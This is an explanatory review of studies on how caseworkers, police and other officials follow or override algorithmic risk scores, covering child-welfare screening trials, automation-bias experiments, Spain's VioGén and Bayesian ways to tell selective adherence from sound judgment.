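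By one measure, the algorithm alone would have been more accurate (51.0 percent) than workers using the tool (46.5 percent). The measure counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was later removed from home or was soon referred again. Workers objected to using either outcome this way, because divorcing parents may report each other out of spite, and a child may enter foster care over a family conflict without any abuse. The workers were mostly trying to judge whether the child was safe now, which is not what the algorithm predicts.

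### Experienced and newer staff

Screeners who had done the job before the tool was introduced relied on it less than those who started afterwards. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool's introduction, with 16 junior screeners who had started afterwards and 49 temporary staff. The three groups received referrals with similar scores. Senior screeners screened in more referrals at nearly every score, and junior screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely.

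Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at noticing wrong scores, or that racial differences in screening depended on experience. Other features of the referrals, including how the technical fault had affected them, accounted for the racial gap that remained at a given score.

The study can't show whether closer agreement with the score reflects better or worse judgment, because it had no reliable record of which children were really in danger. It also can't separate the effect of working longer from the effect of having learned to decide without a score, since senior staff had done both. Eventually no one in the office will have learned the job without a score, so Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies to preserve what senior staff know, especially given the field's high turnover.

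### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to screen referrals, and they could see the tool's scores for a random half of households. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again, so the trial compared consistent access to the score with almost no access.

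Someone first read out the allegation. A team member, usually the supervisor, could then choose to open the tool, and the team discussed the family until everyone agreed on a decision. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases in which they could see one, and they may have looked at it in others without recording it.

The researchers linked these decisions to statewide hospital records. Their harm index combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and emergency visits that better care could have prevented.

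| Outcome | Without score | Change with access to score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by definition) | −0.050 standard deviations | .046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21% fewer) | .068 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60% fewer) | .004 |
| Investigated children found injured | 6.0% | +5.1 points (85% more) | below .05 |

This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that the tool helped. The p-value for the fall in injury admissions is above the conventional threshold of .05, and the p-value for the harm index is only just below it. Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. But all six kinds of visit became less common, and other ways of combining them gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of .100. As a check,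 the researchers also looked at cases in which a team tried to open the tool but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the control group.

Teams did not follow the scores mechanically. They investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the tool, and access to the score didn't make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. Teams with the tool and teams without it both investigated low-scoring and high-scoring children at almost the same rate.

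The teams did, however, choose different children to investigate. The evidence comes from the children they screened out. The trial assigned households at random, so both groups began with the same level of risk. Nobody investigated the screened-out children, so if those in the tool group later came to less harm, their teams must have been better at recognizing which children were safe. The harm index for these children was 0.060 standard deviations lower than in the other group, though the p-value was about .07.

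The pattern was clearest for children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above average with it. Teams still overrode some of the highest scores, but they seem to have become better at choosing which ones.

### How could a score help if nobody follows it?

Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed. Teams' notes offer some support for this. With the tool, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = .059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (p = .039). A high score may have prompted teams to ask whether the new report described an old problem or a worsening one.

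The benefit also came almost entirely from difficult cases. Access to the tool lowered the harm index by about 0.1 standard deviations in the roughly half of cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, and made no difference in the rest. This fits with teams using the score to think through doubtful cases and ignoring it in obvious ones.

Seeing any score, high or low, might also remind people to look at the family's history. The trial can't rule this out because no group received a reminder without a score.

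Another reason to override a high score is that the children in most danger are not always the ones a visit would help most. A child with a score of 20 may already have a caseworker, and 30 percent of children with that score had been investigated within the past year, so another visit might add little. A child with a lower score and a new stepfather might benefit more, although the predicted risk of removal is smaller.

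### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial couldn't include a group in which the algorithm decided which children to investigate, because the law requires investigations in some cases regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened in such a group. They ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed that the top 30 percent would be investigated, the same share that the workers investigated.

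Where the workers and the algorithm would have made the same decision, the researchers used the harm that actually occurred. For children whom only the workers had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been just as well off without a visit, which favors the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they calculated

estimated harm = max(*y* − *R*, *H*)

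where *y* is the child's actual harm, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation and *H* is the harm index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. If a child's index was 0.8 and an investigation reduces harm by 0.5, the estimate is 0.3. The minimum *H* prevents the formula from crediting the algorithm with preventing hospital visits that never happened.

Workers with the tool did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, as long as an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The claim in the paper's abstract that humans and the algorithm together would outperform automation is stronger than this comparison alone justifies. But the comparison deliberately favors the algorithm, so a real automated system would probably have done worse than the estimate. It might also have done better with more data,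 since this tool had no information about the allegation.

Requiring teams to investigate the highest scores would probably also have added little. Such a rule could have helped in the control group, where teams were screening out children with a score of 20 who later came to considerable harm. Once teams could see the score, they investigated many such children without a rule.

### What the trial can say about disparities

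The trial's results on race are much less certain. Only 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-median scores, workers without the tool investigated Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children. With the tool, the two rates were similar. One of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so a different decision about one family with three children would change that group's rate by 13 points. The tool lowered the investigation rate for Black children overall by an estimated 13 points, but this estimate was also imprecise.

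The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income all appeared to shrink by 50 to 80 percent, but none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result. Grimon and Mills later traced that result to an error in how their statistical software combined the estimates, and the February 2026 version corrects the error.

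The evidence is firmer that a rule based only on the score would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool. As in Allegheny County, this doesn't show that workers corrected a bias in the score, because workers whose decisions barely track a score will reproduce little of its disparities.

### What teams said in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines how workers talk about a score, using transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, another Colorado county. The meetings covered 207 referrals. The county had recently introduced a similar tool and randomly chose which teams could see the score. The teams that could see it discussed each referral and made a first decision before opening the tool.

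When the score agreed with the team's decision, workers accepted it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated workers because they had to choose between two options. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, but nobody discussed it.

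When workers disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too much on old reports, gave too much weight to a parent's drinking or did not reflect the circumstances of the case. In one neglect case, a worker argued that a score of 19 was too high because nothing in the report suggested that the child was going without food, and the team screened the referral out.

This is a nearly pure case of selective adherence based on professional judgment. Many of the workers' objections were reasonable, since the tool did leave out the current report, but that flaw applies equally to the scores they liked. For example, a family with no record may get a score of 1 because the software has little information about it. A team that has already decided to screen the family out will find the 1 reassuring, even though it doesn't account for the bruise a teacher has just reported. Workers also misunderstood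 parts of the tool, and some wrongly assumed that it counted a parent's criminal record.

A high score changed only two decisions. In the first, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a worker to raise the child's unexplained cuts again. In the second, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about leaving an allegation of sexual abuse to an already open investigation, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that investigation.

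Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and final decisions (p = .72), which they take as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. The estimate is too imprecise to show that, because a score ten points higher could have been associated with anything from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. More importantly, Grimon and Mills found a similarly flat relationship in a county where access to the score appears to have helped children.

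The transcripts come from a larger randomized trial in Douglas County by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. According to Eiermann and colleagues, workers in that trial who could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills report that discussions also became a little shorter. They add that the trial was too small to detect effects on children, partly because of the pandemic and partly because families could move between groups after a new report.

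### A modest effect that faded

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, they compared the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions, much as Albright compared risk levels in Kentucky.

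When teams could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk referrals and assigned more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive type of investigation. They treated high-risk referrals no differently. The effects were small and occurred mostly in the first months.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that office routines and workers' discretion limited the tool's influence. A more encouraging possibility is that the effect also faded because staff, like judges who see a score in only half of their cases, learned which families tended to get low scores and applied that knowledge in the afternoon. This would shrink the difference between the sessions. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so she isn't a disinterested evaluator, but her results here give little support for using such tools.

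Douglas County teams responded slightly to high scores, while these teams responded to low ones. The score didn't have much influence in either county in the middle of the scale, where workers presumably needed the most help.

### Why selective use helped in one county and not in another

The most plausible explanation is timing. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could affect which questions they asked. In Douglas County, teams already had an answer when they opened the tool, and they treated a score that disagreed with it as something to explain away.

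Suppose a child has a score of 19 because of three old reports about her father, who has since moved out. A team that sees the score early may ask whether he has come back, and learn from the caller that he has. A team that has already decided to screen the referral out may say that the reports are old and move on. Both teams know that the score is based on history, but only the first checks whether that history still applies. If the father had not come back, the first team would have had good reason to override the score.

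The effect of timing remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies varied timing at random. The Douglas County transcripts come from soon after the tool was introduced, when some workers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know what the score meant. Grimon and Mills describe workers who knew what information the tool used and had practised with examples in which the score should not decide the case. Either difference might matter as much as timing.

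Team discussion can't explain the contrast, since both counties used teams, but it may still have helped. Grimon and Mills found that the tool reduced some disparities more in larger teams, but they did not assign team size at random. In Allegheny County, workers told Cheng and colleagues that discussing doubtful cases with supervisors and coworkers helped them check their own biases. The Douglas County transcripts show that coworkers can also help each other dismiss an inconvenient score.

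The two Colorado studies may also disagree less than they seem to, because Eiermann and colleagues counted changed decisions while Grimon and Mills measured children's health. If a team sees the score before it decides, it has no earlier decision to change, so a transcript of its meeting might show no influence even if the score affected the decision.

A few changed decisions can also matter a great deal. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the fall in the worst 1 percent of harm amounts to about 20 children among the roughly 1,400 families whose teams had access to the score, or one child for every 70 families. In Douglas County, a high score changed two decisions in at most 207 referrals, or at least one in every 104. Changes that rare could be worthwhile if they reached the right children, but the Douglas County study did not follow what happened to the two children after the meetings.

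## When do officials defer to the machine across the board?

Officials are most likely to defer when the advice is usually right, checking it takes effort, and they have not yet formed an opinion of the case. The experiments behind this are convincing, but they took place in simulated cockpits. In some public systems, officials almost never override the software. This looks like the same behavior, but a low override rate can have other causes.

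### The cost and benefit of the cockpit aid

Skitka gave 80 students the joystick-and-gauges task, and half of them had the automated aid. Each student had to respond to 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a false instruction on six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure for false instructions in the group without the aid was calculated by subtraction from the other figures.

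| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a false instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed an average of nearly four of its six false instructions, even though they knew the gauges were always accurate and the gauges contradicted it. Almost a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid also missed about 40 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students who had to watch the gauges themselves.

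Even so, the aid improved performance overall. It added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and cost about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If *f* is the share of events it gets wrong, the aid is worth having when

0.13 × (1 − *f*) > 0.52 × *f*

which means when *f* is below about 20 percent. This assumes that students would follow a worse aid just as readily. It also counts every error as equally bad, which a benefits office can't do, since refusing an honest applicant is a different kind of mistake from querying a file twice.

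The students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. They deferred to it anyway, so telling people the true error rate might not make them more careful. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to follow more of its false instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered that question after the session, and students who had just followed the aid throughout may describe their behavior that way whatever caused it.

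Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students working in pairs made both kinds of error just as often as students working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a trained person can check a false instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid gives no instruction.

Professional pilots made these errors too. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. When pilots described their decisions, they also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. An official who explains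 in good faith why he followed a flag could also be remembering evidence that was not there.

These experiments differ from the public-sector ones in ways that make deference more likely. The students had to look away from a demanding task to find the contradicting evidence, whereas participants in the Dutch teacher experiments, which found no sign of automation bias, had it in front of them in writing. The students also saw the aid get dozens of events right before and between its mistakes, while survey respondents see a piece of software only once. Finally, the students had no prior opinions about the gauges, so the cockpit experiments can't show whether a strong view would have stopped them from deferring.

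### Does knowing about AI make people less deferential?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, using the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, those who know a little to rely on it too much, and those who know a lot to judge it about right.

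Researchers combined answers to questions about familiarity, experience and knowledge into a score from 0 to 1. People with the lowest scores switched their answer after an algorithm's advice 20 percent of the time. As scores increased, this rate rose to 25 percent and then fell to 16 percent at the highest scores.

The fall is less certain than the rise. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, a person with background score *b* differs from someone with a score of 0 by

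change in log-odds of switching = 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

This curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of people scored below about 0.31, so for most of the sample, predicted switching rises with background. The 16 percent appears to be the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the published summary, the same equation gives about 19 percent, roughly the same as for people with no background. The raw averages rise and fall as Horowitz and Kahn predicted, with an earlier peak near the average score of 0.23, but few people scored high enough to show how real expertise affects switching.

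Switching isn't necessarily a mistake either. The advice was wrong in a random share of rounds, but someone who followed it from a wrong answer to a right one used it well. People who identified every aircraft in the practice rounds switched 18 percent of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who identified none. The second group had good reason to want help.

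A better measure is the share of switches that improved the answer. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. So knowledge may help people choose when to defer, even if it doesn't make them defer less. The study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone, so it doesn't show what a short course on AI would do for an agency's staff.

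### The 95 percent figure from Spain

Spanish police use software called VioGén to decide how to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks the woman a fixed set of questions and enters her answers, and the software rates her risk of further violence. Each risk level carries compulsory protection measures, according to the official *Datos estadísticos* (2026). These measures range from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button.

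Spanish police officers accept the VioGén algorithm's rating about 95 percent of the time, officials said in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). ABC News gave the same figure in December 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also gives it, citing a 2014 study. Either the rate has stayed about the same since then, or the later reports are repeating the old figure.

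The rules explain part of this deference. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues report that in the version police used until 2024, an officer could raise the risk level but not lower it. Suppose an officer thinks that 5 ratings in 100 are too low and 20 are too high. She raises the 5 but has to leave the 20 alone, so on record she accepted 95 percent of the ratings, though she disagreed with a quarter of them.

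The figure is ambiguous even for ratings that she was free to change:

override rate = (share of ratings she thinks too low) × (chance that she acts on it)

An override rate of 5 percent could mean that an officer thinks 5 percent of ratings are too low and raises every one. It could also mean that she thinks half are too low and raises only one in ten of those, which would be serious deference. To tell which is true, researchers would need officers' own ratings from before they saw the software's, or a group of cases with the rating hidden. The Dane County trial had such a group, and judges often agreed with scores they never saw.

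Officers plausibly do genuinely agree with many of the low ratings. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia report (Martínez Garay, 2025), finds that no further assault follows in the great majority of low-risk cases. An officer who keeps a low rating will therefore usually be right, whether or not she thought about it.

The New York Times reports that current or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. Of the 98 women whose killings a judicial review examined, the software had rated 55, or 56 percent, at negligible or low risk. The ratings still appear to carry some information. Of the 92,000 active cases in 2024, 83 percent were rated as little risk, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. If the ratings were uninformative, about 83 percent of the killings would be expected in that group too,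 though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods. The killings also don't show that officers deferred to the software, because nobody recorded what the officers would have decided without it.

The best hint of real deference concerns workload. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* describes an external audit, which Eticas carried out after the interior ministry did not take up its offer of an internal one. According to its summary, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, officers raise ratings even less often when they feel overworked. Overwork gives officers no reason to agree with the software more, so fewer overrides would suggest that they are checking less. But Eticas acknowledges that its sample of victims and lawyers wasn't representative, and elDiario.es reported that the ministry dismissed the audit for relying on 31 interviews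 when police had made more than five million assessments.

Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early years, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it. He regards this as a strength because the tool reduces officers' subjectivity. An officer's override rate would be low whether she trusts the ratings because she has checked hundreds and found them sound or because she stopped checking years ago. Spain announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

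### Prisons and face recognition

The Catalan prison service uses a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent offence. Treatment boards consider its estimates when they decide how strictly to hold someone, and courts can review their decisions. Martínez Garay finds that RisCanvi identifies low-risk prisoners fairly well but dangerous ones much less well. Many of the people it rates as high risk don't reoffend violently.

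Prosecutors nevertheless tend to give great weight to high and medium ratings in these reviews, without taking into account that these are RisCanvi's least reliable ratings. This could be automation bias, but a prosecutor who already wants to keep a prisoner in a stricter regime also has reason to cite a high rating and little reason to cite a low one. Counting how often officials change a rating would miss this problem, because prosecutors cite the rating without changing it.

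Police face recognition is even harder to describe with an override rate, because a search often produces a list of possible matches rather than one recommendation. A detective who picks one face out of ten has rejected the other nine, but he has still deferred to the software if he assumed that one of them must be right. If the real suspect isn't in the database, all ten are wrong. In Kennedy and colleagues' warrant experiment, American police and lawyers gave a software match about as much weight as an eyewitness identification. That suggests no special deference to the software, though both sources can identify the wrong person.

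### What practitioners told Thea Snow

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about three risk tools. Nine combined the tool with their own judgment, five ignored it and one deferred to it, with two people counted in two groups. Snow calls the combination "artificing", after the economist Herbert Simon's "satisficing", which means settling for a decision that is good enough.

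The practitioner who deferred had told Snow that even five warning flags wouldn't guide her decision. Snow then described a child with five flags whom the practitioner knew and had no worries about. The practitioner said she would investigate at once, because five flags were "very significant". This contradicted her general account of herself, which is a reason for caution about what the other twelve said. Also, staff at two of the four sites weren't yet using the tool in their daily work and were describing what they expected to do.

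Snow doubts that even this was true automation bias. Children's services fear missing a child in danger, so a worker might investigate any alarming sign, whatever its source. Snow found no cases of a worker closing a file against her own judgment because of a low score, which would be clearer evidence of automation bias.

Practitioners who combined the tool's advice with their own judgment didn't always review the advice carefully. Seven of the nine also showed signs of bias in their answers to Snow's invented cases. One case concerned a boy whom the tool rated as low risk apart from poor school attendance. Some practitioners would have treated him as high risk because they already believed that attendance was an important sign of abuse. Others were influenced by a nearly identical case that, in Snow's scenario, the office had wrongly closed the week before. Snow counts this influence as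 bias because these practitioners spoke of being worried rather than of having learned something, but a recent mistake on a similar file is also some evidence that the tool misses such children.

The people who combined the tool's advice with their own judgment generally understood what data the tool used and accepted that their judgment could fail. Those who ignored the tool often misunderstood it. One of them had visited a school about a child the tool had flagged and learned that the child had died. Snow could not tell whether understanding the tool led people to use it, since people who find a tool useful may take more trouble to understand it.

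One practitioner said staff were told not to base decisions solely on the tool, which may be why deference was so rare. Several feared that deference would come later, and one worried that staff would eventually take whatever the tool produced "as gospel and stop speaking to people".

### When checking isn't worth the trouble

A simple model shows why their fear is reasonable. An official who thinks only of his own costs will check a piece of advice when

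*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, as he sees it, that the advice is wrong, *s* is the chance that checking would reveal this, *L* is what an uncorrected mistake would cost him, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose Tom, the benefits caseworker, thinks that one flag in 20 is wrong and that a look through the file would expose half of the wrong ones. A wrongful refusal would cost him two hours of explanations. Checking is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 120 = 3 minutes of his time. If years of good flags convince him that only one in 100 is wrong, it is worth 36 seconds, and he won't open the employer's letter.

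That is why reliable advice can lead people to review it poorly. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a laboratory study in which people diagnosed faults with the help of software that had worked well until then. When it began to make faulty recommendations, every participant turned out to have been checking too little. Tom may be right to check less as the software improves, but he still needs to check enough to notice if it gets worse.

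Time pressure raises *c*. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and the aircraft was more obscured. Adensamer and colleagues point out that managers often introduce such software so that staff will get through more cases, while staff remain responsible for each decision.

Weak personal responsibility lowers *L*. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. In a public office *L* is often small, because most of the harm from a mistake falls on someone else, such as Nadia. A tool imposed from above can weaken responsibility further. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which staff with little say over such a system accepted its decisions without question, but also other research in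 which staff avoided the system wherever they could.

If Tom has no independent information, *s* is close to zero and checking is pointless no matter how much time he has. The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County could compare a wrong score with the caller's account and the family's records. A Spanish officer who has only the woman's answers to the questionnaire has nothing independent to compare the rating with, because the software calculated it from those same answers.

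### Summaries that shape the file

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, change what an official has to check. A risk score is separate from the case file, but a language model can write part of the file by summarizing a long assessment or turning visit notes into a report. The official then forms a first opinion from information that the software has already selected.

Suppose a language model summarizes Nadia's application for Tom. The summary mentions that a payslip shows fewer hours than her form but leaves out the letter about the closed workplace. Tom reads the summary and refuses the claim. The summary contains no recommendation, so Tom has no advice to follow or override. His mistake is closest to an omission error. If a risk flag then comes up, it will seem to confirm his own judgment, even though he based it on the summary.

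For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and others about AI in public services between June and August 2025. One interviewee described a near miss of this kind at a British council. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment and found that the summary stated something completely different. The interviewee said that if the social worker had not read it through, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

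The social worker caught the mistake, so the story illustrates successful review as much as danger. It is also second-hand. Other interviewees thought that public servants relied too much on AI output without reflection, but Lyu and colleagues recorded these impressions without measuring how often staff accepted wrong summaries. An experiment could measure this by giving caseworkers the same file with an accurate summary, a summary that omits one decisive fact, or no summary, then comparing their decisions and how often they opened the original documents.

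Managers don't see much of this use. Interviewees described council staff using ChatGPT secretly and pasting in confidential case notes, and one interviewee reported over a thousand users a month on the council's network. A council that doesn't know which summaries came from software can't check whether anyone reads the originals. Time pressure makes this worse, because staff who use a summary to avoid reading the full document can't find out what the summary left out.

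### Deferring and choosing in the same week

The same official can show both deference and selective adherence. In the model above, *p* is Tom's own estimate of the chance of error, and his opinion of the applicant affects it. On a routine file he has no opinion, assumes the flag is probably right and moves on. When a flag contradicts something he firmly believes, he may put the chance of error at one in two. Checking is then worth 30 minutes to him, and he will go through the file until he finds a reason to reject the flag. A flag that confirms his belief gets no more scrutiny than a routine one. The screening teams in Douglas County behaved somewhat like this, questioning only the scores they disagreed with.

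Suppose Tom handles 1,000 flagged files in a year. He has no view on 900 of them and follows every flag. He has a strong view on each of the other 100, and he follows the 50 flags that match his view and rejects the 50 that contradict it. His adherence rate is 95 percent, the same as that of the Spanish police. His managers would probably conclude that he trusts the software too much, although all 50 overrides came from opinions he held before he saw the flags.

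## How can selective adherence be told apart from sound judgment?

An official who follows only the advice he already agrees with may be reasoning correctly. Researchers can't tell whether he is from his adherence rate alone. They also need to know whether the advice was right, or how the official would have decided without it, and public bodies seldom record either.

### What Bayes' rule allows

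Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after a flag = odds before it × P(flag | inaccurate) / P(flag | accurate)

Suppose the software in Tom's benefits office flags 80 percent of inaccurate applications and 20 percent of accurate ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that an application is inaccurate by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Tom thinks refusing an honest family is worse than paying a dishonest one, so he refuses an application only if he is at least 70 percent sure that it is inaccurate.

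He receives two flagged files. One looks tidy, and before considering the flag he puts the chance of inaccuracy at 20 percent. The flag raises the odds from 0.25 to 1, a 50 percent chance, so he pays. In the other, the nursery's invoice has the wrong address, and he starts at 60 percent. The flag raises the odds from 1.5 to 6, an 86 percent chance, so he refuses. He has followed the congruent flag and overridden the incongruent one, but he gave both the same weight. The flag he overrode even moved his estimate further, by 30 percentage points instead of 26.

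He would not have done better by ignoring his own view. If he had treated each flag as an 80 percent chance of inaccuracy, he would have refused both applicants, even though half of the flagged applicants with tidy files are honest.

Tom's reasoning goes wrong if his 60 percent comes from a stereotype. Suppose 20 percent of applications are inaccurate whatever the surname, but he starts at 60 percent whenever the surname is foreign. Even if he updates correctly after a flag, he reaches 86 percent when the true chance is 50 percent, and half of the people he refuses are honest. A researcher could detect this by recording his estimates before he sees the flags and checking whether about 60 percent of the files he marked "60 percent" turn out to be inaccurate.

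The official may also weigh the same flag differently by group. Suppose he starts at 40 percent for two applicants. For the one with a foreign surname, he lets the flag multiply the odds by 4, reaches 73 percent and refuses. For the one with a local surname, he half suspects a glitch, multiplies the odds by only 1.5, reaches 50 percent and pays.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds by 4 is correct only if the flag adds information that Tom hasn't already used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them raises an alarm, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both raise an alarm based on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent.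 But if both have read the same X-ray in the same way, the second alarm adds no information and the chance is still 6.5 percent.

Treating overlapping evidence as independent is a mistake known as correlation neglect. If Tom's judgment and the software's output were both based on the same short contract, he should stay near 60 percent and pay, but he raises his estimate to 86 percent and refuses.

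Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. In their model, weak software can make decisions worse when the overlap is moderate, and showing people the advice never helps when the overlap is high. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) similarly found that people gained more from an AI model that supplied more of the information they lacked. However, a researcher measuring overlap in a benefits office would have to know what Tom had noticed in each file.

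Tom also needs to know how reliable the flags are. If he sees only a red flag, he can't tell whether to multiply the odds by 4 or by 1.5, so nobody can fairly call either choice biased. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can attribute poor decisions to bias only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best choice. Of 39 studies that claimed to find biased behavior in AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard.

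Hullman and colleagues also judge a decision by the information available at the time. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely hasn't made a mistake even if the day stays dry. Similarly, one wrongful refusal doesn't show that Tom reasoned badly, though a pattern of them might.

### Why adherence rates mislead

Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 flags on applicants from group A and 1,000 on applicants from group B. In the biased office, 30 percent of the flags are correct in both groups, and officials uphold 80 percent of the correct flags in each. But because they find flags on group B more plausible, they uphold 40 percent of the wrong flags on group B and 20 percent of the wrong flags on group A.

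The even-handed office upholds 80 percent of right flags and 20 percent of wrong ones in both groups. There, however, 50 percent of the flags on group B are right, compared with 30 percent of those on group A. In either office,

adherence rate = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

where *q* is the share of flags that are right, *r* is the share of right flags that officials uphold and *w* is the share of wrong flags that they uphold.

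| | Biased office, group A | Biased office, group B | Even-handed office, group A | Even-handed office, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags upheld | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 | 400 of 500 |
| Wrong flags upheld (wrongful decisions) | 140 of 700 | 280 of 700 | 140 of 700 | 100 of 500 |
| Adherence rate | 38% | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| Share of upheld flags that were right | 63% | 46% | 63% | 80% |

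The two offices' gaps in adherence look almost the same, but only the biased office shows selective adherence. It wrongly refuses twice as many people in group B as in group A. The even-handed office wrongly refuses fewer people in group B, even though it follows more of the flags on them.

Equal adherence rates do not rule out bias either. Suppose half of the flags on group A and a quarter of those on group B are right, and officials respond to right and wrong flags as they do in the biased office. They then follow 50 percent of the flags in each group, but wrongly refuse 100 people in group A and 300 in group B.

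### Separating right flags from wrong ones

The obvious remedy is to calculate adherence separately for right and wrong flags, which would expose the biased office. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a gap as large as the one between 20 and 40 percent takes only about 80 wrong flags per group, whereas detecting a gap between 20 and 25 percent would take about 1,100.

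A researcher who found such a gap in a real office would still have to explain it. If officials had demanded less proof against group B, they would have upheld more of its right flags and more of its wrong ones. Instead they upheld 80 percent of the right flags in both groups, so they were worse at telling right flags from wrong ones in group B. Perhaps they stopped reading once a flag confirmed their suspicion. But wrong flags may also be harder to spot in group B's files, for instance because the employers' letters are in another language. To help tell these explanations apart, the researcher could have other officials review the same files with the names removed. If they made the same mistakes, the files would be the more likely cause.

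A public body often learns whether a flag was correct only if it upheld the flag. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers a test for this situation that combines the rate at which officials decide against each group with the share of those decisions that prove right.

The share of decisions that prove right can mislead on its own. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. In one group 71 percent of borrowers repay and in the other 64 percent, only because more people in the first group are far above the 50 percent cutoff. The bank appears to have demanded more of the first group, although it held everyone to the same standard.

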